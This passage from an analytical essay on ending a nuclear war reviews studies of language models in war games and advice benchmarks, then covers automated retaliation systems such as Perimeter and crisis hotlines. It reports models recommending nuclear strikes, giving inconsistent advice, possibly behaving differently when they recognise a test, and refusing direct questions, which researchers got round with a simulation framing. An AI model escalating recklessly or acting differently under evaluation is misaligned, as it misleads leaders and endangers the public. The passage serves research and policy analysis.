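News coverage of the study was more alarming than King's College London's own announcement. HotHardware's *AI Used Nukes With Terrifying Frequency In Tactical War Games Study* reported that at least one side had fired a nuclear weapon in 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* made a similar claim in its headline. The university's announcement, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, instead reported that both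 sides made nuclear signals in 95 percent of games, for example by announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, and that tactical nuclear use was less common.

Payne gives 95 percent for both, so the journalists had not simply misread the paper. The figure for nuclear use is the doubtful one. It counts every step on the ladder from a limited nuclear strike upwards, including two that are only threats, where a side targets cities or prepares a strategic strike but doesn't fire. Payne mentions three occasions when a side made one of these threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The figure also appears to include actions that the accident rule had pushed up the ladder. We therefore can't tell from it how many games included a nuclear strike that a model had chosen.

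Counting by game also makes nuclear use look more frequent than counting by action. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that no model took actions at this level more than 11 percent of the time. Both ways of counting are fair, but a leader who consults a model many times during a war has reason to care about the count by game, because one bad recommendation may be enough to lead to nuclear use.

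### Whether a ceasefire could win

Eight of the 30 options were conciliatory, ranging from symbolic gestures to complete surrender. One was to stop military activities and propose a ceasefire. No model chose any of the eight during the tournament. The most accommodating action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they chose 45 times (6.9 percent of their actions). Payne calls this result "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming".

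The rules probably explain part of it. In each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a five-point lead won the game. A game could also end if one side surrendered, both sides launched all-out nuclear attacks in the same turn, or time ran out. The rules did not provide for a negotiated settlement.

If A proposes a ceasefire, which scores −15, while B continues a full conventional assault, which scores 80, B gains territory. If both propose a ceasefire, the gap between their scores is zero, so neither gains anything and the game continues. Whoever was ahead stays ahead and wins if nothing changes before time runs out. Proposing a ceasefire could therefore lead to a loss but not a win. The players in the CSIS games on Taiwan at least had ready-made settlements to offer each other.

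The scenarios also pushed the models toward escalation. In one, the models were told that backing down would be seen as weakness, and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation. All 46 accidents counted in the forum post were escalations, whereas in a real war some attack orders would also fail to arrive.

The result is still informative because the models couldn't see the scores, so they didn't know exactly how much a concession would lower their own. Some were losing badly and had little left to protect except their population, yet none offered even a symbolic concession to save it. Rerunning the tournament with a settlement that counted as a good result for both sides would show how much of this behavior came from the rules.

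### The same question, five times

A staff officer in a crisis would be asking a model for advice, not playing a game against it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI, comes closer to that situation. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising. They also produced versions of the escalation scenarios with added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising the possibility of a nuclear strike.

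This produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models each answered every prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or it could recommend threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force.

The two nuclear options together made up between 8 percent (ERNIE) and 23 percent (GLM) of each model's escalation answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Actual nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of every model's answers, and Claude never recommended it. The models were much more restrained than Payne's tournament might lead us to expect. But a nuclear threat could still be a serious mistake once nuclear weapons have exploded, because the enemy may not wait to find out whether it is a bluff.

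The models also gave inconsistent answers. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, with Gemini the most consistent at 72 percent and DeepSeek the least at 25 percent. On 24 percent of prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. But consistency didn't make a model safe, since Gemini also recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

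This inconsistency could be hard to notice in a command post. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five on the question A's staff are asking. If three officers each ask it once, the chance that at least one gets that recommendation is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. That officer may present it at the leader's meeting as the model's usual answer, unaware that the other two officers got different answers.

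The answers also depended on the country. Averaged over all eight models, the rate of nuclear options was 31 percent for North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and about 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the differences in the answers may be appropriate. But if A's staff ask a model what it would do in B's place, the answer may depend heavily on which country B is.

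The added sentences about survival and a strategic nuclear strike had less effect. They significantly raised the rate of nuclear options for three of the eight models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT and GLM.

This benchmark doesn't test advice on ending a war. Models had to choose from listed options, so they couldn't recommend sending the enemy a private message, making a conditional offer or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the prompts, the models chose it in 19 percent of escalation answers and 39 percent of the others. The alternatives they suggested mostly combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, as many real offers to end a war would. One example was diplomacy backed by pressure.

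### Language, settings and instructions

Small changes to a question can affect a model's advice more than which side is winning. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest with a country without nuclear weapons. Each model answered each of three scenarios 30 times in each of four languages. In one scenario, the nuclear-armed country was already winning easily and had no need to attack.

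In that scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Gemini Pro 3.1 did so in 53 percent of runs in English and 13 percent in Japanese. When the country was losing, using Japanese made little difference to either model's recommendations. Five other models recommended a launch most of the time in every language.

Touchent then tested whether the language of the question mattered more than the language the model reasoned in. When the question was in English, Claude Sonnet recommended a launch 93 percent of the time if told to reason in English and 37 percent of the time if told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often mentioned moral harm and the deaths of millions, although neither was in the question.

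The jump from 40 to 93 percent in English may be the more worrying result. The only change was an instruction to do all the analysis in English, which the model was already using. An officer could easily write a similar instruction without suspecting that it might affect whether the model recommended a nuclear attack.

Other changes may make advice less aggressive. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera's experiment with a small model, Mistral-7B. Cutting the model's temperature (a setting that controls how random its output is) from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average escalation score by 48 percent. In a separate test, telling the model to write down some thoughts on de-escalation before acting reduced the score by 57 percent. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8 percent.

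Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict LLMs in national security are premature. That seems too confident given their evidence. They tested one small model, with ten simulations for each change, and every simulation began with no war under way. Escalation still increased over the 14 days, only more slowly. They also couldn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims, so a model that gave in to every demand would have scored very well.

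If a model's most probable answer is a bad one, lowering the temperature also makes the model repeat it more reliably. A government that used this setting might mistake consistent advice for good advice.

### How far the results apply to real advice

The obvious objection to Payne's study is that playing a leader is different from advising one. A model that plays a reckless premier may be following its instructions. This objection applies less to the studies by Touchent and by Jensen and colleagues, who asked models for recommendations. GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies, so comparing its results also helps assess the objection.

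| Test | What the model faced | How often GPT-5.2 went nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended | A long game with no early deadline | Level of tactical use or above in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | A game it would lose if behind at the end | Level of tactical use or above in 100% of games |
| Touchent | A launch that guaranteed victory, with no possible retaliation | Launch in 93–100% of runs |
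| Jensen and colleagues | A request for advice, with no winner | Nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because a long game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons and a single question gives it only one. But the differences are so large that neither "hawk" nor "dove" describes GPT-5.2 well. Its recommendations seem to have depended mainly on what the task rewarded. Payne and Touchent rewarded winning, and Touchent designed the scenarios so that a launch was always the best move. The same model may give A's staff very different advice if they ask how to win the war than if they ask how to end it.

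Models can often tell that they are being tested, and may behave differently when they are. Touchent's instructions said the exercise was an academic simulation, because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. An officer asking in a real crisis might therefore get a refusal where the test recorded a launch. A model might also behave well because it recognises a safety test, then be less careful in real use.

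Newer models have also replaced the ones in these studies, so we shouldn't assume that today's models share GPT-5.2's sensitivity to deadlines or Claude's sensitivity to Japanese. A more capable model won't necessarily fix the problem, because it may just be better at pursuing the wrong goal. A government would have to test the exact system it planned to use, with its own instructions and documents, and test it again after every update.

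Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, accept that games between LLMs can show how LLMs behave, but argue that these games reveal little about how people would act in a nuclear war. That is a good reason not to use them in place of human war games, but they are still relevant here because a government that takes advice from a model needs to know how the model behaves.

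They also offer a plausible explanation for the aggression. Models learn from what people have published, and the classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. Governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it, while officials voice their doubts in private. Much less has been published on how to end a nuclear war. Panda and Reddie suggest that strategists should write more about how to tolerate defeat when the alternative is general nuclear war, partly because future models will train on that writing.

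### What a good test would measure

A test of advice on ending a war should start after the first nuclear explosions, as in the war between A and B. The model would advise a leader, and its options would include pausing, sending a private message, offering terms and asking for more information. A settlement that both governments could accept would have to count as a success. The scenario should include accidents that make matters worse, accidents that stop an attack, and some halt orders that fail to reach a unit.

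The model's judgement of ceasefire offers would be one of the most important things to measure, and a test has to count both the tricks it misses and the genuine offers it warns against. Suppose it reads 100 offers from B, of which 80 are genuine and 20 are tricks, and it warns about 18 of the tricks and 32 of the genuine offers. Testers who looked only at the tricks would think it excellent, because it caught 90 percent of them. But 32 of its 50 warnings are wrong, and each wrong warning could prolong the war.

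Testers could also give the model the same facts twice, asking it to advise A the first time and B the second. If it tells each government that the same ceasefire line is unfair to its own side, its advice will make agreement harder. Testers should also repeat every question many times, with different wording, deadlines and languages. They should put the same questions to experienced officials, because Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models'.

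The most informative test would have one group of officials work through a simulated crisis with the model and another group without it, then compare their decisions. Officials may trust the model too much, as people often do with automated aids, so it can do harm even if it gives sensible answers when tested alone. Even a bad answer can help if it makes officials notice something they had missed.

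### Where a model could help

It is probably safer to use an LLM to add to a leader's list of options than to shorten it. The staff lose a few minutes if the model suggests a bad option or a far-fetched objection, but they may never find out if it removes a good option. A's staff could write their own options first, then ask the model what they had left out and how B might misread each one. Panda and Reddie recommend something similar for war games, with LLMs helping human players think through the enemy's likely responses.

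If participants in the Guardian Tiger III exercise had asked a model how North Korea might see the attack on the Kim family's villas, its answer could well have included the fact that these were the leader's homes. That answer would have been useful if it led someone to consult an expert on North Korea before the attack, even if it didn't correctly predict Kim's reaction.

A model could also search hundreds of intercepted messages for any sign that B wanted to talk, as long as it showed the original messages next to its summary. A leader who was sure that B wanted total war could then read B's own words, which would help with the problem that Davis identified in 1989. The model could translate the messages too, although a person who speaks the language should check anything that might be an offer.

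When staff ask a model to recommend what to do, one answer isn't enough. They could ask the same question ten times within minutes, changing the order of the options and leaving out the deadline in half of the runs. If seven runs favour a conventional reply and three favour a nuclear threat, the leader should see that split and be told if the nuclear threats appeared only in runs that mentioned a deadline.

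## Whether to delegate or automate retaliation

A government that fears an attack could kill its leaders must decide before a war what its forces should do if that happens. It can give commanders the authority to fire, leave them sealed instructions, or build a system that releases the weapons under preset conditions.

State B has a strong reason to arrange for retaliation that doesn't depend on its leader. On the earlier figures, at least one of its 20 launch units would survive a disarming strike about 98.5 percent of the time. But suppose State A also has a 60 percent chance of killing or cutting off B's leader. If nobody else can give the order, the chance that B retaliates falls to 0.985 × 0.4, or about 39 percent. Delegating authority in advance restores it to 98.5 percent, so A has much less to gain from attacking first.

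Soviet planners worried for years that their forces could not retaliate after a first strike. Andrian Danilevich, a general who worked on Soviet war plans, recalled in interviews held by the National Security Archive that early missiles took five or six hours to fuel and another two or three to fit with warheads, so a second strike would have been practically useless. Danilevich thought later missiles had solved the problem. But Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said in an interview for the Pentagon that well-informed officials still doubted their forces could absorb an attack and respond (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*).

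### Delegated authority and sealed letters

By the end of 1959 President Eisenhower had approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack had killed the president or left no time to reach him. Later presidents kept versions of this pre-delegation. Until October 1968 the plans called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or a mistake. President Johnson then changed the plans so that commanders could respond to one country alone and would not answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. Under the old rule, an accidental attack by one country could have led to a nuclear war with both while the United States had no president to end it.

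Each new British prime minister handwrites four identical letters, one for each missile submarine, telling the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the British government. The crew lock the letter away unread, and the captain opens it only after concluding that this has happened. The options reportedly include retaliating, holding fire, using the captain's own judgement and putting the submarine under an ally's command. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, so an enemy can't know what they said.

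One advantage of the letters for ending a war is that a prime minister can use them to order the captain not to fire. Their weak point is that the captain has to judge whether the government still exists. One reported test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting, and a hidden submarine may have few other ways to check.

### What would set off Perimeter

The Soviet Union's backup system, Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985. Its best-documented part is a missile that carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and broadcasts launch orders as it flies over the country.

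The fullest account of how it works comes from Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped to build it and who described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson for *Wired* in 2009. In that account, a launch requires the following steps:

1. A senior official switches the system on during a crisis. At other times it is mostly dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
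3. The system checks its links to the General Staff. If they work and there is no further sign of attack for a while, probably between 15 minutes and an hour, it shuts down.
4. If the links are dead, launch authority passes to whoever is on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

The people in the bunker would then have to decide whether to fire. The journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's summary of Thompson's article mentions a single man with a launch button.

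Soviet insiders disagree about whether the Soviet retaliation system needed a human decision to launch. In December 1992 Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the missile forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that the system would launch every remaining missile with "no need for anyone to push a button", and that it was off except in a crisis. Nine months later Surikov said that his team had designed such an automatic trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. Both records are based on notes, not recordings, and Akhromeev had died in 1991, so he could not confirm Surikov's account. The accounts are easiest to reconcile if the Soviet Union built the rockets and sensors but left the final decision to launch to officers, as most later specialists think it did.

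Thompson told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that the system was still in place but on lower alert. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was working, but its present condition is unknown.

Moscow kept Perimeter secret, although a secret system can't deter anyone. When Thompson described it to James Woolsey, a former head of the CIA, Woolsey replied, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Yarynich explained the secrecy by saying that Perimeter also protected against hasty decisions by Soviet leaders. A leader who saw a doubtful warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation no longer depended on the leader's survival. That is a benefit, since it weakens the case for launch on warning. But Perimeter can also falsely indicate an attack, which RAND analysts treat as one of three main routes to an inadvertent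 nuclear war.

### North Korea's law

North Korea made its arrangement public in a 2022 law, which calls for a strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if an attack endangers the command system. South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders in a war, and the law looks like a response to those plans.

"Automatically" may mean only that officers have standing orders, and there is no public evidence of a machine like Perimeter. The condition is also much looser than Yarynich's, because an attack could endanger a command system without destroying it or killing anyone, so a conventional bomb on a radio station might be enough to meet it.

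| Arrangement | What has to happen first | Who makes the last decision | What could call it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| American pre-delegation | An attack, with the president dead or out of reach | A senior commander | An order from the president's successor |
| British letters | The captain concludes that the government has gone | The prime minister in advance, or the captain | Contact with a surviving British authority |
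| Perimeter, in Yarynich's account | Activation, a nuclear explosion and dead links | Officers in a bunker | Restored contact with the General Staff |
| North Korean law | An attack that endangers the command system | Not public | Not public |

### A ceasefire with the line down

Making retaliation more certain makes an attack on B less attractive before a war, but during a war it can restart the fighting against the wishes of B's own leader.

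Suppose B has a fully automatic system that launches three missiles if a nuclear weapon explodes on B's soil and the system then receives no signal from the capital for an hour. B's leader switched it on after A's first strike. At 11:10 a power failure cuts the system's line to the capital. The leader is alive in a bunker outside the city, talking to A's leader over a neutral embassy's satellite phone, which has no connection to the system. At 11:50 they agree to stop firing at noon. B's staff try to switch the system off, but the command has to travel over the dead line. The missiles launch at 12:10, and A's leader has about eight minutes to decide whether the ceasefire was a trick.

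The system has worked as B designed it. In peacetime the two conditions protect against mistakes, because a false explosion signal and a long break in communications are unlikely to coincide. After a real explosion, the first condition holds for the rest of the war, and a broken cable is then enough to cause a launch. If the line fails for more than an hour on one day in five, the chance of a launch during three days of talks is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent.

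Officers in a bunker would improve B's chances. They could hear the ceasefire announced on the radio, though they might suspect a forgery, and they could wait if no more weapons were falling. A could help by not attacking the line, but B would have to tell A where it runs, and A could use that information to cut it.

### Threatening to let a computer decide

A government could also use automation to win concessions. Strategists compare nuclear crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested whether giving a computer control of a launch would similarly pressure an opponent to back down.

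The study surveyed two samples of the British public and one of Members of Parliament. In its scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia in 2030, and President Putin threatens to fire at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russia's sensors detect NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

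| Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would fire if NATO acted | Support for NATO acting anyway | Perceived risk of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher with automation | Lower, with strong opposition at 20% against 10.9% | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
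| 117 MPs, October 2024 | No significant difference (about 39% in both versions) | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

The first survey stated that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz dropped that sentence from the other two because a real system might have an override. Each member of the public read only one version of the threat, while the MPs read both in random order.

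Automation made the MPs somewhat more willing to back down, even though they didn't think it made a launch more likely. This is puzzling because automation was supposed to work by convincing people that Russia would fire. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought a computer-controlled threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The survey didn't test either explanation.

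The size of the effect on MPs also depends on the measure. An earlier version of the paper, *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), includes a third threat, a vague warning from Putin that doesn't mention nuclear use. On a seven-point scale, MPs were 0.56 points more opposed to acting after the automated threat than after the vague one. They were already 0.39 points more opposed after an explicit nuclear threat under Putin's control, so most of the increase came from mentioning nuclear weapons rather than from automation. The nine-percentage-point drop in the table counts only whether MPs supported action, and it amounts to about ten people in a sample of 117.

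Schwartz and Horowitz call automating retaliation extremely dangerous and do not recommend it, but they want governments to prepare for enemies who might try it. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they describe the Soviet system as defensive and worry that a state could use a new one to protect a conquest. They also write there that the automated threats were more credible, which is true of the public samples but not of the MPs.

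### From survey answers to leaders' decisions

Some evidence suggests that leaders react as the public does. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer compared 162 effects in experiments run on both elites and the public. More than 98 percent went in the same direction for both groups, and almost 90 percent didn't differ in size between them. But other researchers have found larger gaps on nuclear questions, and here the MPs differed from the public on whether automation made a deliberate or accidental launch more likely.

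Unlike the MPs, a prime minister would have secret intelligence and would probably call Washington before deciding. More importantly, respondents were told that the system was on. A real leader would have to guess, because Putin could announce an automated system and secretly leave it off.

In the summer of 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online exchange with President Trump. In response, Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. This one exchange proves little, but it illustrates how the target of such a threat can escalate. In the war between A and B, A might even try to destroy the launch system first, which was not an option in the survey.

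### Whether a leader would give up the decision

According to New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, fully autonomous nuclear weapons are "not terribly likely", because the decision to use nuclear weapons is the last one national leaders would hand over. Soviet history mostly supports this. Hoffman writes that officials who saw the plan for a fully automatic system thought it was crazy.

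Leaders may not enjoy having the power to order retaliation. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (2009) recounts a Soviet general's memory of a 1972 exercise. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, trembled when he was asked to push a button, and he wanted to know whether it was definitely an exercise. Generals who see this reaction may want a retaliation system that doesn't depend on the leader.

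The refusal argument is also weaker for a state that could lose everything in one strike. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that leaders without a secure reserve might see automation as protection against decapitation. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a podcast episode, discusses the claim that Russia, unlike the United States, needs an automated nuclear chain of command. A dictator has another reason to consider automation, since it avoids giving launch authority to a general who could plot a coup.

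Even so, automation would probably be a mistake for B. A weak state is likely to have poor sensors and few backup communication links, so its automated system would be more prone to false alarms than a superpower's. Sealed orders to a few officers would give most of the same protection. The idea also has supporters in strong states. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in 2019 that the United States needs its own Dead Hand because faster and stealthier weapons leave too little time to respond.

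### Ways to call it off

If B is determined to arrange retaliation in advance, it can at least keep a way to stop the retaliation. Governments publish very little about how they would do this, so most of what follows is inference.

The simplest change is to wait longer before launching. Suppose repair crews have a 25 percent chance each hour of restoring the line to the capital, and that A, if it is still attacking, destroys 5 percent of B's remaining launch units each hour.

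| Wait before launch | Chance that a living leader is still cut off | B's units left if A keeps attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 75% | 19 |
| 4 hours | 32% | 16 |
| 12 hours | 3% | 11 |
| 24 hours | 0.1% | 6 |

Six units could still destroy several of A's cities, so waiting a day may weaken B's deterrence only slightly. The calculation underestimates repair times, because fallout could keep crews away from a broken cable for days.

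B could also make delegated authority lapse after 48 hours unless the leader renews it, so a commander who lost contact would eventually lose the right to fire. But A could kill the leader and wait two days for the authority to lapse. A time limit therefore works better for a short period of danger, such as a leader's move between bunkers, than as a permanent guarantee of retaliation. Coded locks would help enforce the limit, since a commander couldn't fire with an expired code. British submarines have no such locks, so their crews can launch without a code from shore.

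If a launch requires a positive human order, loss of contact cannot cause one by itself. Two officers would have to decide at that point whether to launch, and their instructions should tell them to check for a ceasefire first. They need to know what a genuine ceasefire announcement would contain, and a phone number for a neutral embassy would also help.

Finally, B needs a cancellation code. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Moscow cabled its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without its approval and to confirm receipt. This exchange depended on a working link. A secret code could work over any channel, because the crews would trust the code rather than the channel. B's leader could read it out on the radio, or even over one of A's transmitters.

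A thief could use the same code to switch off B's retaliation just before an attack. To limit the damage, each code could pause retaliation for only 12 hours, and each further pause would require a new code. If A stole a code and attacked at the rate in the table, B would still have about 11 units when the pause ended.

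## Reaching the enemy while the war is going on

Suppose State A's leader wants to offer State B a ceasefire from noon. The offer has to reach B, B has to be able to tell that it is genuine, and B's staff have to understand it as A meant it. It also has to come from someone who can bind A, because an offer from a general whose launch crews take orders from somebody else isn't worth much.

If an hour passes without a reply, A will have trouble working out why. B's leaders may not have received the message, may think it is a forgery, may still be discussing it, or may have decided to fight on. If B sent a short acknowledgement before deciding how to respond, A would at least know that the message had arrived.

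### Twelve hours for a letter

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Washington and Moscow had no direct line. On 26 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, sent President Kennedy a long letter suggesting a way to end the crisis. It reached the American embassy in Moscow at about 9:43 a.m. Washington time. Embassy staff had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections. The first section reached the State Department at about 6 p.m. and the last at about 9 p.m.

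Kennedy had not yet answered when Radio Moscow broadcast a second letter, at about 9 a.m. on Saturday. This one also demanded that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers had to guess whether Khrushchev had changed his mind or others in the Kremlin had overruled him. The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without asking Moscow, and Khrushchev had no quick way to explain this to Kennedy.

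Kennedy's reply went out at about 8:05 p.m., and the White House also gave the text to the press so that it would reach Moscow sooner. Khrushchev accepted over Radio Moscow at 9 a.m. on Sunday. Broadcasting was the fastest method available, but it meant making concessions publicly. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that a Western Union messenger collected his coded telegrams to Moscow by bicycle.

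Khrushchev and Kennedy had time for these delays because nobody was firing nuclear weapons. A and B could fire all 40 of their remaining launch units in the 12 hours that the first letter took.

### The Moscow–Washington line

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it on 30 August. It was a teleprinter link, not the red telephone shown in films. Written messages are easier to translate accurately than speech and give leaders time to think. Each government wrote in its own language, and the other translated the messages.

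The cable for the Washington-Moscow hotline ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio link through Tangier. In 1965 a Finnish farmer ploughed through it. The two governments agreed to add satellite links in 1971 and fax in 1984, and they moved to email in 2008.

The line was useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used it to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading there were only going to investigate. Two days later the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used it to threaten military action if Israel didn't stop its advance. Even that threat was useful, because Johnson learned from it how seriously Moscow took the matter.

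The China specialists Freeman and McFarland write in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026) that Washington and Moscow used the line dozens of times during the Cold War. But neither government has published a full list of those uses, and we can't know which crises would have gone worse without the line.

### Unanswered calls to Beijing

The United States and China set up a telephone link between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. They added video to the defence link in 2015. Chinese officials have often been slow to respond in a crisis or have refused to talk. The cases below come from Freeman and McFarland, and some of the calls went through channels other than these two links.

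| Year | What had happened | China's response |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake | Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided | The foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the American ambassador |
| 2020 | Beijing feared an American attack before the US election | The top American general got through and reassured his counterpart |
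| 2022 | The Speaker of the House, Nancy Pelosi, visited Taiwan | The American defence secretary and top general couldn't reach their counterparts |
| 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | The defence minister refused the defence secretary's call |

Freeman and McFarland report that Chinese leaders see hotlines as seatbelts for speeders, because they let American forces operate close to China with less fear of an accident. Chinese officials also don't want to talk until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days. As Fortune (2023) explained after the balloon incident, the system doesn't let generals on opposing sides resolve problems directly in real time. China's defence minister doesn't command the forces, so even if he answers a call, he can't promise that they will stop.

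The 2020 call is the most encouraging precedent for ending a war, because it suggests Beijing will listen when it thinks an attack may be imminent. But one peacetime call is weak evidence of what would happen after a nuclear explosion. China may also prefer a go-between. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024) notes that China has often used third parties, as in the early 1970s, when Pakistan passed messages between Beijing and the Nixon administration.

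Both governments are still trying to improve their direct links. Sputnik's *Chinese, US Military to Sign Memorandum on Strengthening Contacts in Crisis* (2026), relaying Chinese state television, reported in September that the two militaries had agreed to sign a memorandum as soon as possible. They discussed additional channels in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). This time the American side seems to be causing some of the delay. Церковный (2026), in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов*, cites a *South China Morning Post* report that disagreements within the US administration were slowing the talks.

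### How India and Pakistan stopped in May 2025

India and Pakistan have had a hotline between their directors general of military operations since the 1970s, but they haven't always used it. In March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile into Pakistan and reportedly didn't use the hotline to explain.

In May 2025 the line helped stop a serious conflict between the two countries. On 22 April gunmen had killed 26 civilians in Pahalgam, in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* reports that the two sides struck each other's military bases between 6 and 10 May. Almost 70 people died.

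At 15:35 Indian time on 10 May, Pakistan's operations chief, Major General Kashif Abdullah, spoke to his Indian counterpart, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai. They agreed to stop all firing from 17:00, which gave them 85 minutes to tell their forces. Within hours there were explosions in two cities in Indian-controlled Kashmir, and each government accused the other of breaking the deal. The next day India sent what The Financial Express calls a "hotline message" warning that it would respond to further violations. The two generals spoke again on 12 May, and the ceasefire held.

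The governments disagree about who deserves credit for the ceasefire. Indian officials said a direct military call, not diplomacy, had produced it, according to Business Today's *India, Pak agree to stop action on all fronts* (2025). President Trump announced that the United States had mediated it. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Vice President Vance had spent two days in contact with top officials on both sides, including both prime ministers. Pakistan's prime minister thanked Trump, while its military spokesman denied that Pakistan had asked for a ceasefire.

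These accounts are more compatible than the governments suggest. The Americans probably helped to persuade each side that the other was ready to stop, and the generals then set the time. India had a reason to play down the American role because it has long rejected outside mediation over Kashmir, while Trump had an obvious reason to play it up. The disagreement may have made the ceasefire easier to accept, because each government could tell its own public that it hadn't given in.

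A and B could divide the work in the same way, with a neutral government doing the persuading and the officers who run the forces settling the details. But in May 2025 both capitals were intact, the telephones worked and nobody had used a nuclear weapon.

### Whether the lines would survive

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argues that today's hotlines may fail in the war they are meant to help end. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he cited one of the last public assessments of the Moscow line, from the early 1990s, which found that the line's main parts had essentially no protection against blast, other nuclear effects or jamming.

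The location of the terminals is another weakness. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020) quotes a 1987 warning by Ashton Carter, later the American defence secretary, that the line could work in a nuclear war only if both sides spared each other's capitals. He also expected messages between enemies to be harder to deliver than orders within either military. Governments already spend heavily on protecting links to their own forces, and Ruhl thinks they could protect a link to the enemy in much the same way.

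Ruhl admits that the technical details are probably classified and that he may be wrong. The lines may also have improved since the 1990s. In a small war they may never be attacked, since four explosions could easily leave every cable between A and B working.

That last point doesn't fully answer his argument, which is also the basis of his case for funding this work. A very large nuclear war could kill hundreds of times as many people as a small one. A line that works after four explosions but not after 40 would fail while most of those people could still be saved.

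### A hotline built for nuclear war

CATALINK is a proposal for a text-only hotline that all nine nuclear-armed states could use, even after nuclear explosions. It grew out of workshops in 2019, where Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested a system simple enough for rival governments to check for themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank in California, now runs the project. A message would travel as follows:

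1. The leader's staff type a short text into a "Puck", a small computer that does nothing else, and the Puck encrypts it.
2. A device called the Broker chooses a route, such as the internet, a satellite or CATALINK's own backup network.
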